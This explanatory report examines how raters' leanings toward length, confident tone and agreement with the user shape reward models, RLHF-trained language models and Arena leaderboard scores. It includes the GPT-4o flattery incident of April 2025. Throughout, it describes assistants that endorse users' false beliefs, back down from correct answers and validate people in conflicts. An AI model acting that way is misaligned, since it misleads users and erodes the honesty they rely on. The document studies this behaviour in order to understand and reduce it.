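# How human judges' biases enter the training and evaluation of language models

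## How human judgements train and rank language models, and what counts as bias

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Training on a large body of text makes it fluent and fairly knowledgeable, but predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Developers narrow the gap by asking people which of two answers is better and training the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People's judgements also determine how models rank on public leaderboards. In this report, a judge is anyone whose judgements are used in either process, and a rater is a judge who is paid to compare or score answers.

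Judges have some leanings they would admit to if asked, and others that come from the hiring company's written instructions. They don't notice others, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with them. Any of these leanings can affect the finished model, the leaderboard or both. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's slant comes from its judges and which of their habits are responsible.

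### From a verdict to a trained model

OpenAI developed the recipe that made RLHF popular for chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result served as the base model, meaning the model before the training step in question. The remaining steps use comparisons between answers.

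Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the base model writes two correct answers, one of 40 words and one of 120. A rater picks the longer one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, developers still reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The label is also relative, so if both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is still labelled "chosen".

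Developers rely on comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A single ranking also produces many comparisons. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

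P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that a judge prefers A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best fit gives the longer one a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher.

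Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training ideally produces. A high reward therefore shows that an answer beats the alternatives, which may all be poor. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* adds a second limitation. The reward combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface, into one number, so nobody can tell from it how much came from length.

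In the last step the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without it the model could wander into kinds of text that the reward model scores badly, in the sense of inaccurately. OpenAI used an algorithm that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and nudges the model toward the better-scoring ones. The ideal end point of all this nudging has an exact form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

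p_new(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The symbol β stands for optimisation strength. At β = 0 the model stays as it was, and larger values push it harder toward high reward. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse, so in their version β divides the reward.)

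In the sky example, suppose the base model writes the long and short answers equally often, and the reward model scores the long one 0.41 higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the long answer 60% of the time, just as often as the raters chose it. With β at 5 the share is 88%, and with β at 10 it is 98%. Real training only approximates the formula, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters could lead the model to give the long answer almost every time, even though no rater held a strong view about length.

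Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the language model on the preference labels in one step, without a separate reward model. But it assumes the same Bradley-Terry formula and has the same objective, so the raters' leanings still enter the model.

### Votes as rankings

Leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry formula differently. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after that.

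Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had gathered around 240,000 votes for *Chatbot Arena* from some 90,000 people by January 2024. They fit the formula to the votes by giving each model one score, whereas a reward model gives each answer a score. The site had earlier reported Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but they switched to Bradley-Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. The site has since published its ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which also implements the Bradley-Terry model.

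The published scores resemble chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November 2026 with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. On the chess scale, Carbon's 7-point lead means it should win about 51% of its decided votes against Argon. It should win about 56% against Kimi K3, which was 22nd with 1488 points.

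A feature that wins 60% of votes between equally good answers is worth about 70 points. If judges liked length as much as the raters in the example do, a model that always wrote longer answers than its rivals would gain more points than the gap between first and 22nd place. Blind voting keeps a model's reputation from influencing judges, but they can still be influenced by visible features of the text, such as length.

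### Explicit and implicit bias

The distinction between explicit and implicit bias comes from social psychology. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) reviewed decades of experiments in which something influenced people's judgement without their knowing it. They defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that affect how a person feels, thinks or acts toward people and other social objects.

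Several of the experiments Greenwald and Banaji cite resemble a rater's job. In one, male students gave essays by a female student higher marks when an attached photograph showed an attractive author. In another, two groups watched the same teacher, who acted warmly for one group and coldly for the other. The first group found his appearance, accent and mannerisms more attractive. The participants denied that liking him had affected these judgements, and those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less. Greenwald and Banaji remark that people would often regard such judgements as less than optimal if they knew what had influenced them.

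Psychologists have since argued over the word "implicit". Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, prefer to use it for anything researchers measure without asking the person directly, whether or not the person is aware of it. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, think this confuses how something is measured with whether the person is aware of it. People usually notice how a reaction-time test of their associations is affecting them, so a slanted score need not be unconscious. They define a bias as an effect of a cue on behaviour, and call it implicit only if the person is unaware of that effect. They also argue that a bias is a pattern of behaviour that needs explaining, so it makes no sense to explain it by saying that people "have" a bias.

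Their definition covers only cues to social categories such as race and gender, but the same reasoning applies to length and tone. For judges of language models, an explicit bias is a leaning that the judge or the employer states or would acknowledge, such as a written instruction or a declared political belief. An implicit bias shifts verdicts although nobody has stated or noticed it. Researchers look for implicit bias by varying one cue, such as the length of an answer, while holding everything else equal.

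That test can show that length affected the votes, but someone would also have to ask the voters to establish that they were unaware of it. A rater who says that longer answers are more useful may pick them just as often as one who sincerely claims to judge on accuracy alone. Their preference labels would then be identical, and a reward model trained on either set would come out the same. The difference matters mainly for remedies, because an employer can rewrite an instruction, but a rater cannot easily drop a habit he does not know about. Drawing attention to the influence may help. In a telephone survey that Greenwald and Banaji cite, people reported better lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the effect disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather.

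### Bias in the judge and bias in the output

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong. It is distinct from a judge's preference for agreement, and neither can be safely inferred from the other. A model may be sycophantic because the base model already flattered users before any rater saw its answers, or because the reward model picked up a pattern that the raters never intended.

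Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish three quantities: the bias in the raters' choices, the resulting tilt in the reward, and the change in the model's behaviour after training. They show how the third can vary while the first two stay fixed. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the base model's answers that have the feature. If the base model always or never produces the feature, this factor is zero and training does not change the feature's frequency.

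In the running example, the long answer has a reward lead of 0.41. With β at 1, a base model that writes the long answer half the time moves from 50% to 60%, and one that writes it 1% of the time moves to 1.5%. The same leaning among raters would therefore change the first model's output noticeably and the second's very little, at least at this optimisation strength.

A leaderboard vote does not alter the model, so if voters on Arena favour long answers, that bias affects only the score.

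### Bias needs a target

A rater who prefers a 120-word answer to a 40-word one may be judging well if the user asked for a thorough explanation, but is making a mistake if the user asked for one sentence. Someone therefore has to state what the rater was supposed to judge, because the vote alone doesn't show whether a preference for long answers is a bias.

Gawronski and colleagues do not require a bias to be an error, because they consider standards of accuracy in social perception arbitrary. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it would not work for training a model. Everything that makes an answer better is also a cue that shifts verdicts, so a rater's reliable preference for correct answers would count as a bias, and no developer wants to remove that preference.

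So the target has to come from outside the votes, and what counts as bias depends on the target chosen. If the aim is to reproduce what raters like, and raters generally like longer answers, then a reward model that rewards length is accurate. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about rewards that track an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A skew in such a reward means that someone specified the check badly, whereas a skew in a reward learned from people's choices reflects what those people favoured. The latter becomes a fault if the aim is truth, the user's longer-term interest, or anything else that can differ from what raters like.

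Targets can also change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked raters in the final evaluation to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. A vote for a helpful but risky answer could therefore be right during training and wrong in the final evaluation. On contested political questions, there may be no target that everyone accepts, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a bias exists.

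### Noise and bias

Raters also make mistakes when they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. These errors are noise, and they behave very differently from bias when a developer pools several verdicts.

Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong, and each of five raters errs independently 20% of the time. The majority then picks the right answer 94% of the time. Adding more raters would bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

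Now suppose that the two answers are equally good, and that each rater picks the longer one 60% of the time. An even-handed procedure would choose each answer half the time. A majority of five raters picks the longer one 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. Voting amplifies this bias because all the raters share it, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out.

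Cleaning data by majority vote therefore enlarges the tilt toward longer answers. A reward model trained on the individual choices would give the longer answer a lead of 0.41, while one trained on the majority verdicts of five would give it a lead of 0.77, nearly twice as much. Collecting more individual choices without voting leaves the tilt unchanged and only makes the estimate of it more precise.

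Raters can agree because they share a bias, so agreement does not show that they are unbiased. Raters who all picked the longer answer every time would agree on 100% of pairs. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. Two raters who each err independently 20% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, so moderate noise would produce roughly the same figure. OpenAI also split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. They had evidently learned something that the groups had in common, which could be a sense of quality, a shared bias or some of each.

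## The case that raters reward agreement and training amplifies it

Raters might share a bias toward answers that agree with the user, and many researchers attribute much of the sycophancy in chatbots to it. They argue that raters choose agreeable answers slightly too often, so the reward model gives those answers a slightly higher reward, and training then amplifies this small difference into a strong tendency to agree.

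### Agreement in existing preference labels

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study from Anthropic, began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five adjusted their answers to suit the user. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes backed down, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

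The companies had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the difference in reward is a weighted sum of the features:

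r(A) − r(B) = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃

Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each weight a measures how much its feature counts when the other 22 stay fixed. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data did about as well.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also had better chances, so the raters were rewarding both truth and agreement. But nobody had varied agreement while holding everything else equal, so its apparent effect may partly come from some quality that wasn't among the 23 features.

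In a newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. They used an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had drawn on; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries meant to capture diverse values. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

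| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this agreement was deserved. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in all three datasets, by about 14 percentage points in the first two. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Arena, a 3.4-point advantage in HH-RLHF, and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

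Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that raters generally want flattery, and that the bias depends on who is judging, what they are judging and what they have been asked to do. But they also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong.

### Flattery against correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above corrections. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true,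 the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

The researchers then had five human raters compare each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. The raters tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These comparisons favoured the sycophantic answers. Each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, whereas the human-written corrections gave no further detail, so the 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The human raters did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so their mistakes on hard items look more like being fooled by a good argument than wanting to please anyone.

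### When the judge is the person flattered

People may judge differently when the flattery is aimed at them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their lives and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

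*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the work, published in *Science* with an additional experiment. Its three experiments included 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had already judged them at fault, and read a single reply. Across all three, people rated the flattering advice 9 to 15% higher in quality.

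The same flattering advice made people 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering advice. At least in the imagined disputes, then, people gave higher ratings to advice that outsiders would have considered worse.

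Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. They called the approving model "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. This fits an implicit bias, because people who believe they are rewarding an honest assessment won't think to correct for how much they enjoyed it.

It is less clear how well these results apply to preference labels. The experiments compared approval with condemnation and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants' dislike of harsh criticism, especially in the live chats, where the critical model condemned people whether or not they had behaved badly. Each participant also saw only one kind of advice, whereas an RLHF rater compares two answers side by side.

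*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark from Cheng's group, uses preference data to compare chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The chosen answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, objects that this scoring counts warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible pass *ELEPHANT*, but most fail the *FIGS* test of whether an answer supports the user appropriately. The objection seems right insofar as kindness and tact don't require endorsing anything false. Of the features *ELEPHANT* measures, accepting the user's framing is the closest to sycophancy in the sense used here, and the raters showed no preference on that feature.

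### How training enlarges the tilt

Even a small tilt in the labels could matter a great deal after training. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its old probability times exp(βr), divided by Z. The share of agreeing answers after training is therefore

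E[A × exp(βr)] / Z

where E is an average over the base model's answers and Z is E[exp(βr)]. Subtracting the original share, E[A], gives

change in agreement = (E[A × exp(βr)] − E[A] × E[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

This is the covariance theorem. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when the base model's agreeing answers have larger values of exp(βr), on average, than its corrections. The theorem holds for any reward, whatever its source, and for any other feature in place of agreement.

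Because A is either 0 or 1, the result can also be written as a rule about odds:

odds of agreement after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections.

Suppose that the base model agrees and corrects equally often, that all its agreeing answers are equally good, and that all its corrections are equally good. Judges prefer agreement 60 to 40, so agreement gets the same reward lead of 0.41 as the long answer about the sky, and m₁/m₀ is 1.5 to the power β. At β = 5, the trained model's odds of agreeing are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time. A base model that agreed only 10% of the time would agree 46% of the time after the same training.

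The 60–40 split is close to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in two of their datasets. If Arena's ratio of 28.4 to 19.8 held for false beliefs, the same evenly split model would agree 86% of the time at β = 5. With Community Alignment's ratio of 15.8 to 14.3, it would agree 62%. These percentages are only illustrations, since both ratios include users who were right, but they show how much the choice of judges could matter.

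### From labels to the reward gap

For weak training there is a simpler rule. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the theorem becomes

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections)

where p is the base model's share of agreeing answers. The difference in the last bracket is the mean reward gap. If it is positive, a little training makes the model more sycophantic. In the example, at β = 0.1, agreement rises from 50% to 51%. At β = 5 the approximation would give more than 100%, so one has to go back to the full formula.

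The gap comes from labels that compare an agreeing answer with a correction, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. Labels that compare two agreeing answers, or two corrections, can't show which group judges prefer. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a judge picks the agreeing answer. The statistic they propose is the average log-odds:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

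Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two rewards. Averaging the log-odds over all mixed pairs therefore gives the mean reward gap exactly. If raters split 60–40 on every pair, both averages are 0.41.

Counting how often the agreeing answer wins would be easier than calculating B, but it can give the wrong sign. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the log-odds of a 1% chance are −4.6, which lowers the average.

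Very weak training would make this model slightly less sycophantic, mainly by removing the absurd answers. But once β passes about 0.1, agreement is higher than at the start, and at β = 1 it reaches 57%. By then the absurd answers have almost disappeared, leaving plausible flattery, which judges prefer to correction. A developer who checked only the average reward would have missed this rise in agreement.

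Training can also reduce agreement, as Shapira and colleagues show. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while one correction in twenty has a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. If answers start evenly split between agreement and correction, agreement rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2, because stronger training shifts more weight to the few corrections with a reward of 3.

These results assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any pattern of rewards, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets none of these conditions, which could change the predicted effect. Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. B can then be positive while the reward gap is negative, although Shapira and colleagues prove that the signs agree if B is large enough compared with the error in the fit.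 If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the proof covers a 60–40 tilt only when the fitted probabilities are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues had released. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to answer accurately and correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human preference labels, then scored the answers.

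Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. On most prompts, corrective answers had the higher average reward, so light training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

Some of the tilt may reflect the answers' tone or length rather than agreement. The instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their position, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that scores encouraging language highly would show the same tilt.

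They next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection. This method leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. For any answer, let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. The answer is selected only if the other N − 1 do not beat it, which has probability U^(N−1). Hence

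change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

When the highest-scoring answer is selected, only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny lead can have a large effect. If the base model agrees with the user half the time and every agreeing answer scores just above every correction, selecting from five answers produces agreement 97% of the time, because a correction is selected only if all five answers are corrections.

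As predicted, when N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. Across all prompts, a version of the same language model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version its training started from.

The best-of-N result is less surprising than it might look, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It does show that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another language model writes without them. No human raters took part, so the experiment can't show whether raters caused the tilt. The RLHF comparison is more relevant to that question, but it covers only one pair of models.

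Sharma and colleagues had found more mixed results at Anthropic. Using the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to praise work the user liked. The covariance theorem allows for such differences, since the direction of the change depends on the prompts and on the answers the base model tends to write.

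A harder test started with a version of Claude 1.3 instructed to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, when the Claude 2 reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers, its choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%. In this test, the reward model failed to remove sycophancy that was already present. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) find in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy in three open models predates preference training.

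### A penalty for agreement

If the reward has a tilt towards agreement, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. For prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

r_corrected = r − λA, with λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.41, which cancels the lead and leaves agreement at 50%. If the original reward already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change how those answers rank against each other. The resulting model is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does.

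The correction only prevents training from increasing sycophancy, so any already in the base model stays. It also requires a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. And a developer who could reliably identify false beliefs across millions of prompts would be close to being able to reward truth directly, and so would need the correction less.

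Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single average value. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar agreement signal. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would.

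### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement with a false belief. Raters may like an answer that sounds supportive, even if they do not share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that agrees with them.

The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater is then the one who made the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on labels from independent raters.

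If they are right, the misconception contest run by Sharma and colleagues understates the problem, because its raters were judging answers to somebody else's mistake. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't clearly support the conjecture. Flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when people discussed their own conflicts in live chats, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined being in someone else's conflict in written scenarios. If the conjecture were right, we would expect a larger effect for people's own conflicts. This is weak evidence against it, though, because the chats and scenarios differed in many other ways. A proper test would have users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

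### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' own ratings involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and soon found that it was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably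 amplified the shift.

The covariance theorem makes this explanation easy to follow, because mean reward gaps add up when a developer combines rewards. In an invented example, correction leads by 0.5 on the main signal and agreement leads by 0.3 on the thumbs signal. With equal weights, correction leads by 0.2 overall. If the developer halves the weight of the main signal, agreement leads by 0.05. In the simple example with an evenly split base model and β = 5, that would raise agreement from 27% to 56% without any change in users' tastes.

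Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problems, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of user approval as the new reward.

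By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users who press the thumbs buttons wrote the prompts themselves, so the incident fits the conjecture about users rating answers to their own prompts. This link is an inference that OpenAI does not draw. The company reported no comparison with independent raters, and it had changed several things at once. Thumbs ratings also differ from preference labels, because users rate one answer at a time and only when they choose to. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it has committed to blocking future launches over qualitative warnings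 even when the A/B results look good.

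## The case that raters reward style, confidence and familiar wording

Besides agreement, raters may favour length, confidence, neat formatting or familiar phrasing, regardless of how good the content is. To attribute a model's habits to raters, researchers have to show both that a cue shifts raters' choices and that training on those choices changes the model. For most of these cues, the evidence for one of these claims is much stronger than for the other.

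### Length

The first models trained with RLHF wrote longer answers than the models they started from, and researchers mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it to the reward model. Its main evidence comes from WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 comparisons in which human raters judged answers to open-ended questions. The raters favored longer answers only slightly, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a small language model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (pieces of text, often whole words).

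To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers from before and after training by length and compared rewards within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. A second run tripled the penalty for drifting from the base model, which kept the lengths closer together. The total gain was smaller in that run, and 15% of it remained after the same comparison. Answers grew only to 120 tokens, which is consistent with the idea that strong optimisation turns a small bias into a large one.

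The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for getting close to a target length. OpenAI models imitating human raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time. The model trained on the raters' choices did only slightly better, at 58%.

Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers averaged 141 tokens, longer than the 118 of the model trained for length, yet they won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed something else, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. All the judges were simulated, and they may have a length bias of their own.

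The 56–44 tilt toward longer answers mattered so much apparently because the reward model had learned little else. It predicted the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. On most training pairs, it gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in many cases where the raters had chosen the shorter one. After the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

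Balancing worked much better on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where readers' upvotes served as labels. The trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to answers from an ordinarily trained model 57% of the time. The reward model evidently had something other than length to learn from in this data, so the harm from a length bias depends partly on how clearly the labels reflect quality.

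These were small models from 2023, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds that the answers people chose were slightly longer than those they rejected, and calls the effect consistent but modest.

### Confidence

A confident tone can mislead a rater about whether an answer is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by varying the tone. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language.

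One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality. A second group marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors the answers really contained. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
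|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowdworkers marked less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained about twice as many. Complex language had no comparable effect.

The percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each instruction, and were testing their own hypothesis. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. But those differences can't explain why crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

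Another result suggests that raters form a general impression first and let it affect their other judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. The raters marked more factual errors in these irrelevant answers, even though irrelevance doesn't make an answer false and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Students made much the same mistake in the experiment that Greenwald and Banaji cite, when they disliked a cold teacher's accent.

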